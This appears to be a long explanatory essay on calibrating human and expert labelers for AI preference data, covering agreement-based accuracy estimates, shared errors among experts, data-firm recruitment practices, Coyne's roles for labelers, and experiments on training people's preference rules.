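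*PhysicianBench* (2026) takes each task from a real request for advice, and its answer from the board-certified subspecialist who had already responded. Eleven clinicians, most of them in internal medicine, checked that the benchmark represented the specialists' answers faithfully and that nothing in it endangered patients. They didn't have to supply the specialists' judgment themselves, which is a sensible division of work, but each answer still rests on one specialist's opinion.

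Tests with checkable answers cover only part of an annotator's job. An applicant who spots every wrong dose may still be poor at deciding how much to tell a frightened patient. These tests work best for rejecting applicants who miss serious errors, not for ranking those who pass.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

As with ordinary labelers, developers can estimate experts' accuracy from how often the experts agree with one another. Dawid and Skene proposed the standard method in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from the answers in their records, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The method treats the right answer to each item as unknown and assumes that, given the right answer, each expert's mistakes are independent of the others'.

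The full method estimates a separate error rate for each possible right answer. It can therefore describe a cautious physician who often calls safe responses dangerous but rarely calls dangerous ones safe. A computer starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out. It uses the current answers to estimate each expert's error rates, then uses those rates to update the probability of each answer. For three experts, the update is

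P(answer is k) ∝ π_k × θ₁ × θ₂ × θ₃

Here π_k is the estimated share of items whose right answer is k. Each θ is the probability of an expert's actual answer if k is right. The computer stops when the estimates no longer change.

For two-way comparisons, the shortcut described earlier for labelers is enough, provided that each response is equally likely to be better and each expert makes mistakes equally often in both directions. Suppose three experts have judged the same comparisons:

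| Experts | Agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

As before, c is 2a − 1, where a is an expert's accuracy:

c₁ = √(0.48 × 0.36 / 0.24) = 0.85

c₂ = √(0.48 × 0.24 / 0.36) = 0.57

c₃ = √(0.36 × 0.24 / 0.48) = 0.42

Converting back gives accuracies of about 92%, 78% and 71%. Expert 1 has the highest accuracy because the other two agree with expert 1 more than with each other.

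These estimates change how the developer should combine the answers. The odds that expert 1's answer is right are about 12 to 1, compared with 3.6 and 2.5 to 1 for the other two. When experts 2 and 3 both disagree with expert 1, the odds in expert 1's favor are 12.2 / (3.6 × 2.5), or about 1.4 to 1. The method therefore chooses expert 1's answer over the majority's, with a 58% probability that expert 1 is right.

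The calculation requires the experts to judge many of the same comparisons. With 200 comparisons, the standard error on the 62% figure is 3.4 points. If the observed rate had been 58%, the formula would have given expert 1 an impossible accuracy of 102%. The formula also can't be used to distinguish a good panel from a terrible one, because experts who were right 8%, 22% and 29% of the time would produce exactly the same agreement rates. The developer therefore has to assume that the experts are right more often than not, which is usually safe, but less so for questions designed to exploit a common misconception.

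### When two experts share a mistaken training

The assumption that experts make mistakes independently is a bigger one. Suppose experts 1 and 2 trained at the same hospital and learned a rule that has since turned out to be wrong. The rule gives them both the wrong answer on about 15% of comparisons. On the rest, their mistakes are independent, and expert 1 is right 86% of the time and expert 2 is right 77% of the time. Expert 3 trained elsewhere and is right on 90% of all comparisons.

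The agreement rates would again be 74%, 68% and 62%, so the method would give the same estimates as before:

| Expert | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 78% | 65% |
| 3 | 71% | 90% |

The method ranks the best expert last. A developer who trusted it might drop expert 3 and would follow expert 1 whenever the two disagreed.

The same problem occurs with AI models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used the method to estimate an upper limit on how often pairs of models agree on false claims. This limit could fall below the measured rate, because the method can count agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true.

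A fourth expert can expose the problem. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) compares the estimates from different groups of three. In its experiments with four classifiers, the estimates were consistent when mistakes were nearly independent and conflicted when they were strongly correlated. Suppose expert 4 makes independent mistakes and is right 85% of the time. The estimate of expert 1's accuracy would still be 92% using experts 1, 2 and 4, but 72.5% using experts 1, 3 and 4. The conflict shows that someone should investigate, but not which estimate is right.

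This check will miss an error if too many of the experts share it. A developer can reduce the risk by recruiting experts who trained in different places and decades. It can also test them on topics where professional advice has recently changed, since those who learned the old advice will tend to miss the same questions.

### What researchers can still teach

Researchers do know some things the experts don't, such as what the model is for, who will use it, how the developer wants responses to look, and what the model should refuse to do. A physician can't be expected to guess whether a response is meant for a patient or a nurse, so feedback about the intended reader would make the labels more valid.

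Format is mostly the developer's choice. In HealthBench Professional, 150 of the 1,135 criteria, or about 13%, concerned things like formatting and asking for context. Researchers could reasonably write gold labels for many of these, but people who know medicine should write them for the other 985.

HealthBench suggests that calibrating physicians on policy could be especially useful. Across its seven themes, physicians disagreed most about seeking context (30.0% of cases) and least about hedging (19.2%). When a user leaves out important details, the model can ask for them, answer in general terms, or do both. The developer can choose a default and explain it to everyone, but physicians would still have to decide which missing details matter medically.

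Calibration goes wrong when researchers apply a general preference to a question that depends on expert knowledge. Suppose one response clearly tells a user to stop taking a blood-pressure drug today, and another tells them to speak to a doctor first. Researchers who like direct answers might prefer the first. A physician may prefer the second because stopping some of these drugs suddenly is dangerous. If the researchers mark the physician wrong and explain that users want direct answers, the physician may learn to reward dangerous advice, which would raise the agreement rate.

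Researchers should ask an expert for the reason behind a judgment before they correct it. If the reason concerns the product's purpose or style, the researchers can decide. If it depends on a medical claim, they should check the claim with another physician. Some reasons will involve both. For example, a rule that keeps responses short could also remove a warning that patients need.

Judges' reasons are useful even when their verdicts match, because an agreement rate counts every match as a success, whatever the reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared language models with clinicians as judges of whether medical responses were complete. When a model and a clinician both called a response incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time and entirely different omissions 30.2% of the time.

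### How data firms recruited professionals in 2026

Many developers buy data from firms such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 instead of recruiting experts themselves. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes these firms as middlemen between professionals and AI companies. Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day by August 2026, according to a New York Times article that The Star republished.

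Mercor relied heavily on credentials and interviews. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a Mercor listing for experienced financial advisers or people with professional qualifications in financial planning, investment analysis or accounting. It offered $90 to $150 an hour for work that included checking how a model built portfolios and planned retirement withdrawals. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI system interviewed applicants, tailoring its questions to their field, and that Mercor's staff then reviewed the interviews. Those hired graded models' work against detailed rubrics.

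Josh Dzieza's March 2026 report for The Verge and New York Magazine describes how Mercor recruited Katya, a pseudonymous worker who had been a journalist and then worked in content marketing. An AI interviewer asked her specific questions that seemed to be based on her résumé. A few weeks later, Mercor offered her work on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.

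She joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal responses and lists of criteria for judging them. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Mercor canceled the project within days. Her next job was to rate conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The onboarding session took place on Zoom on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

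On the first project, managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told Katya which company the data was for or what it would be used for, though one worker's experience can't show how all these projects ran. Data firms may have commercial reasons for this secrecy, but it keeps workers from learning much of what developers are best placed to teach. Workers who don't know a model's purpose have to guess what its users need, and differences between their guesses will look like disagreements about quality.

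The firms also monitored how people worked. Dzieza's report, which Longreads quotes, mentions each platform's "mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that contractors had to install time-tracking software and that some had been caught using AI to rate AI responses. Time records can help catch people who rush, but an expert who works slowly can still be wrong. When a contractor passes the work to a language model, the contractor's qualifications are no longer evidence of the labels' quality.

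## Whether agreement with researchers means better labels

Training a physician to match researchers can make the physician's labels worse, but the same training could greatly improve the labels of someone who had been skimming the responses. The argument that calibration makes labels more valid rests on four premises:

1. The labels have a target, meaning something that makes one answer better than the other.
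2. Researchers are closer to that target than untrained labelers are.
3. Training passes on the researchers' reasons and not only their verdicts.
4. Someone measures success by something other than the same researchers' labels.

Each premise is plausible for some comparisons and doubtful for others.

### Is there anything to get right?

Ghafouri and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that there is always a real preference for a label to record. They examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had made one up on the spot in 14. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In another dataset, someone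 gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

These cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. They are also scores rather than comparisons, and someone who wavers between 54 and 87 might still reliably prefer the neutral answer to a rude one.

Training can also give labelers a definite target that doesn't depend on the opinions they already hold, such as the correct dose of a drug or a company's written policy on discussing celebrities.

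The objection is much harder to answer when a developer wants to find out what people think. An annotator whom researchers had taught to score neutral answers highly might give 87 both times. The scores would be more consistent and closer to the researchers' own, but only because the researchers had supplied the opinion.

### Are researchers closer to the target?

Researchers seem to be better than crowdworkers at catching factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, the "experts" were the researchers themselves, who carefully checked 300 responses for each type of error and caught errors that crowdworkers missed. *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports that when crowdworkers judged accuracy, short, correct answers got an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors got 955. With those ratings, the correct answer would win only about 51% of the time. Expert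 annotators did better, though they missed some errors too.

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) compared crowdworkers with one of its researchers, using an answer key that didn't depend on the researchers. The task was to guess from census data whether people had high or low incomes. Crowdworkers were right 65% of the time after practice rounds that showed them the right answers, while the researcher, who knew the data well, was right 75% of the time. This is weak evidence, since only one researcher took part and the crowdworkers' figure has a standard error of eight points.

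Some of the researchers' advantage may come from taking more care and time, so paying labelers to work more slowly could help as much as training them to agree with researchers. Labelers who have passed a screening test and practiced for months may also be at least as accurate as researchers. In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, the agreement rates are consistent with researchers being right 84% of the time and labelers 90%, although those estimates are very uncertain.

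Suppose a labeler is right on 90% of comparisons, researchers are right on 84%, and the two agree on about 77%. If the researchers trained the labeler to copy them perfectly, the labeler would change 228 of every 1,000 answers. About 84 of the changes would correct a mistake and 144 would introduce one. Agreement would rise to 100%, but the labeler's accuracy would fall to 84%.

| Labeler's accuracy before training | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy after |
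|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64% | 100% | 84% |
| 84% | 73% | 100% | 84% |
| 90% | 77% | 100% | 84% |

Copying would help the weakest labeler a great deal and harm the best one, but the developer would see perfect agreement from all three.

No labeler could copy a researcher this well, because nobody can reproduce another person's random slips on comparisons that person hasn't labeled. But labelers can learn researchers' habits. Suppose half of the researchers' mistakes come from preferring fuller summaries, which leads them all to the wrong answer on the same 8% of comparisons. If a labeler picked up this habit and otherwise judged as before, agreement would rise from 77% to 84%, as it might in an ordinary, successful training program, but accuracy would fall from 90% to 83%.

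The best reply is to use a better reference, such as the majority vote of three researchers. That vote would be right about 93% of the time if their mistakes were independent, so even a labeler who starts out right 90% of the time could improve by copying it. But the vote would not correct a bias the researchers share, such as a fondness for fuller summaries. Researchers can also limit their corrections to subjects they clearly know better than labelers, such as what the product is for.

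### Learning the reason as well as the answer

Suppose researchers reject a long response because it contains an invented statistic. A labeler who hears only the verdict might conclude that researchers like short responses. If researchers often choose shorter responses for other reasons, this mistaken rule would raise the labeler's agreement rate. Explaining the reason for the rejection should help, but a busy labeler may still judge by length, which is much easier than checking statistics.

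A developer can find out what labelers learned by testing them on pairs where the reason and the shortcut lead to different choices. For example, a labeler who learned to check facts, rather than to prefer short responses, should choose a long, accurate response over a short one that contains an invented statistic.

Feedback can teach people more than a list of answers. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 254 native Czech speakers saw pairs of texts and tried to pick the one a person had written. One group got feedback after every pair, while the control group got none until the end. The group with immediate feedback became more accurate and better at telling when they were likely to be right. Participants started with mistaken ideas about AI writing, including how rigid its style would be.

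This experiment used ordinary text, so it is closer to preference labeling than a computer game would be. But its feedback was based on a fact, namely who had written each text. Labelers might learn just as easily from feedback based on a researcher's opinion, even when that opinion is wrong. A bad reason can do more damage than a bad verdict, because labelers will apply the reason to comparisons that nobody has discussed with them.

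### Checking the answers that changed

Researchers who studied performance appraisal usually scored raters against the same expert standard that the raters' training had taught. AI developers who want to avoid this may find that many preference comparisons, such as which of two condolence messages is better, have no outside measure.

A developer can check whether training improved the labels without an answer key for the whole dataset. Suppose training changes a labeler's answer on 20 of 100 comparisons, always to the one the researchers preferred, so agreement rises by 20 points. The developer could show those 20 pairs to people who don't know which answer came before training and which came after. If they find the new answer better in 14 cases and worse in six, accuracy has risen by eight points. If they find it better in six and worse in 14, accuracy has fallen by eight points.

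These judges can check for factual errors by looking up the answer, but when they compare condolence messages they can only add another opinion. The developer therefore has to decide whose opinion the labels should reflect.

### What the labelers are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers often leave undecided whether agreement with researchers means better labels. He distinguishes three roles labelers might have, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and the answer is different for each.

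In extension, labelers stand in for designers who lack the time to judge everything themselves. They should answer as they think the designers would, and the designers can overrule them. It therefore makes sense to select labelers for agreement with researchers and train them with researcher labels. But a researcher who chose the wrong summary in haste would presumably not want labelers to repeat the mistake. Labelers should copy what the researchers would choose on reflection, and an experienced labeler may be closer to that than one researcher's first answer.

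Labelers can instead supply evidence about something the designers want to find out. The designers would then be irrational to ignore labelers just because they disagree. Training labelers to copy a researcher destroys information, and the loss is larger than the earlier example suggests. Three labelers who are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes will be right 97% of the time by majority vote. If they all copy the same researcher, their majority will be right only 84% of the time. Even seven independent labelers who are each right only 70% of the time would do better than that, reaching 87%. Real labelers share some of their mistakes, so the benefit of adding labelers would be smaller, but there is no benefit if they only repeat the researcher's opinion.

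Labels may also be meant to measure what a community thinks. Suppose 40% of the public finds a song lyric offensive and the researchers don't. If the researchers train labelers until everyone calls the lyric harmless, the labels will be perfectly consistent but won't reflect public opinion.

In the authority role, labelers represent the public and help decide how the model should behave. Their views count because of who they are, even if they have no special knowledge. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". He thinks such a group can have authority only if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. Members selected because they agree with the designers can't claim to represent anyone else. Requiring high agreement among members isn't sensible either, since members of the public disagree with each other.

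Coyne also says that calibrating labelers with worked examples suppresses their independence. This seems too strict. Judges explain the law to jurors without taking over the verdict, and researchers could similarly show representatives how to spot a fabricated citation. But the representatives would lose their independence if the researchers corrected their views on how to weigh free speech against offense.

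The next table lists the roles that Coyne recommends for four kinds of question. The last column applies his reasoning to agreement rates.

| Question | Recommended role | What high agreement with researchers would show |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers | Labelers have learned the style the designers want |
| Is a medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Little, unless the researchers checked the dose |
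| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | Evidence about community opinion | Labelers and researchers share a view that others may not |
| Should the model say who won a disputed election or decline to answer? | Authority | Nothing about whether the decision is legitimate |

#### InstructGPT and mixed aims

Coyne reads InstructGPT mainly as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", since they had written the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. Testing whether applicants agreed with the researchers fits this reading well. But the researchers also named their labelers' preferences and their customers' prompts as influences on the model, and said they weren't claiming that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

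Coyne's main charge is that projects mix incompatible aims. He calls OpenAI's screening test self-defeating because it rewarded agreement about sensitive text while also seeking knowledge of different groups. He similarly criticizes Anthropic's 2022 project, which let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves but discussed hard cases with them on Slack. The Anthropic example is less convincing. A researcher who settles a question of taste replaces the worker's judgment, but one who points out that a link is fake gives the worker better evidence.

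OpenAI told labelers to make sure that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't make clear whether to use company policy, community standards or their own judgment. Coyne suggests that labelers could have chosen different standards, which may partly explain why they often disagree. If he is right, naming the standard could raise agreement without changing anyone's opinions. But he has no experiment showing how much disagreement arises this way.

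Mixed aims can also mislead the public. If a company says it deferred to experts or representatives of the public but kept only those who agreed with its researchers, it appears to have handed over responsibility for the model's behavior when it has kept control.

Extension and evidence don't conflict when the designers themselves want the labels to follow an outside standard. If OpenAI's researchers wanted the model to avoid words that a particular community finds insulting, a labeler who recognized an insult they had missed would serve their preferences by disagreeing with them. Coyne says that designers in this position should select labelers for their ability to follow the outside standard, not for their similarity to the designers. So "our preferences" doesn't by itself justify copying researchers' labels, because the researchers may care about what they were trying to get right rather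 than about their own answers.

Coyne recommends separate labeling processes for separate qualities, each with its own way of choosing and checking labelers. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict. But it would at least prevent a developer from using one agreement rate to assess both a labeler's judgment of tone and their medical knowledge.

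### When researchers know the true reward

In their driving-game study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check their results against a known reward. They wanted to change how people turned that reward into preferences without changing the reward.

They tested two rules for comparing routes. The points rule favors the route that has earned more so far. The final-score rule favors the route that still allows the highest total. The vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is four moves away. After three moves toward it, the vehicle has −3 points but can finish with 47. After three moves away from it, collecting a coin each time, the vehicle has 0 points but can finish with at most 46, even if it collects the coins again on the way back. The points rule therefore favors driving away from the goal.

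The researchers tried to influence people's choices by displaying the relevant totals, training people to use a rule, or rewording the question. Training included calculation exercises and 12 practice comparisons with feedback. The table shows how often choices matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Points rule | Final-score rule |
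|---|---|---|---|
| Totals on screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

After training in the original game, people followed the two rules equally well. Training on the points rule increased agreement much more, because untrained people already leaned toward the final-score rule. A developer who looked only at agreement with the intended rule would have thought the points training worked better, even though only the final-score training improved the driving.

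People also often disagreed with the points rule, even though they had been trained to apply it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they gave it an average of 4.2, compared with 6.3 for the final-score rule.

The choice of comparisons also contributed to the poor driving. Most of the pairs showed two routes of three moves each. If the algorithm wrongly adds two points to the reward for every move, both totals rise by six and the preferred route stays the same. These pairs therefore can't show whether a move loses or gains a point, and a vehicle that gains points by moving may have no incentive to finish. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which one route reached the goal early, the points rule led to near-best driving more often. Labels that follow a rule faithfully can still be a poor guide if the comparisons leave out something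 the algorithm needs.

In the first game, agreement with the intended rule rose but results didn't improve. In the second, training people in the final-score rule didn't make them follow it more closely, but the algorithm still learned to play well more often from their choices than from the control group's.

Both findings need repeating because each of these groups had only ten people. The groups also may not have been fully comparable. In the first training experiment, the researchers replaced people who failed checks of attention and understanding, excluding nine of 19 from the control group, nine of 19 from the points group, and only one of 11 from the final-score group. The training may have helped people understand the game, but the exclusions also mean the final groups were no longer purely random samples.

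The experiments show that training can change the standard people apply, and that following a standard closely doesn't guarantee a good result. They don't show how large either effect would be in labeling for language models. Participants learned the exact value of every coin and obstacle, but nobody can give labelers a similar list for what makes an answer tactful. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between their rules largely disappears when people judge a single response. They expect the work to matter more for language models that carry out long sequences of actions.

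### Telling labelers the truth about the model

Labelers may also need to know what the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car will sometimes swerve, a labeler who prefers that road may teach the car to take it and so cause it to go over the edge.

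They first tested this with simulated labelers and an agent moving around a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent took a random action some fraction of the time, and the labeler assumed a particular rate for this. The table shows the average reward after training, where higher is better.

| Randomness the labeler assumed | Actual 0% | Actual 10% | Actual 30% | Actual 50% |
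|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Training went best at three of the four levels of randomness when the labeler had an accurate belief about how randomly the agent acted. At the other level, where the agent acted randomly 10% of the time, a labeler who assumed it was perfect did better than one who knew the truth.

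Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If the labeler misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the agent's expected reward falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.7, the loss is at most about 3.3δ, and if γ is 0.99, it can reach 100δ. The proof assumes that labelers follow their beliefs without error and that the agent learns each situation separately. Language models don't learn that way, since training on one prompt can change their responses to many others.

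The team then tested whether real people's beliefs affect their preferences. It recruited 259 people and, after attention checks and balancing the groups, analyzed responses from 46 in each of three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster option and a more cautious one.

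People who saw the crashes preferred caution more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The study shows that a video can change labels, but the researchers didn't train a car on these preferences, so it doesn't show whether the labels improved.

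The change would be an improvement if the car really did crash often, because the crash video would then have given labelers useful information. If the car almost never crashed, the same video would have misled them and changed their labels in the same way. Dandekar and colleagues therefore distinguish truthful calibration, which shows labelers a representative sample of what the agent does, from manipulation, which selects examples to push them toward a preferred answer. They leave open what a representative demonstration would look like for a language model.

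Researchers could manipulate labelers in this sense without telling them anything false. Suppose a team that likes short responses chooses 20 practice pairs where the longer response is padded, and none where the extra detail is useful. Every correction would be accurate, and labelers would probably agree with the team more often afterward. If the team instead drew practice pairs at random from the model's output, labelers would also see some cases where the longer response was better.
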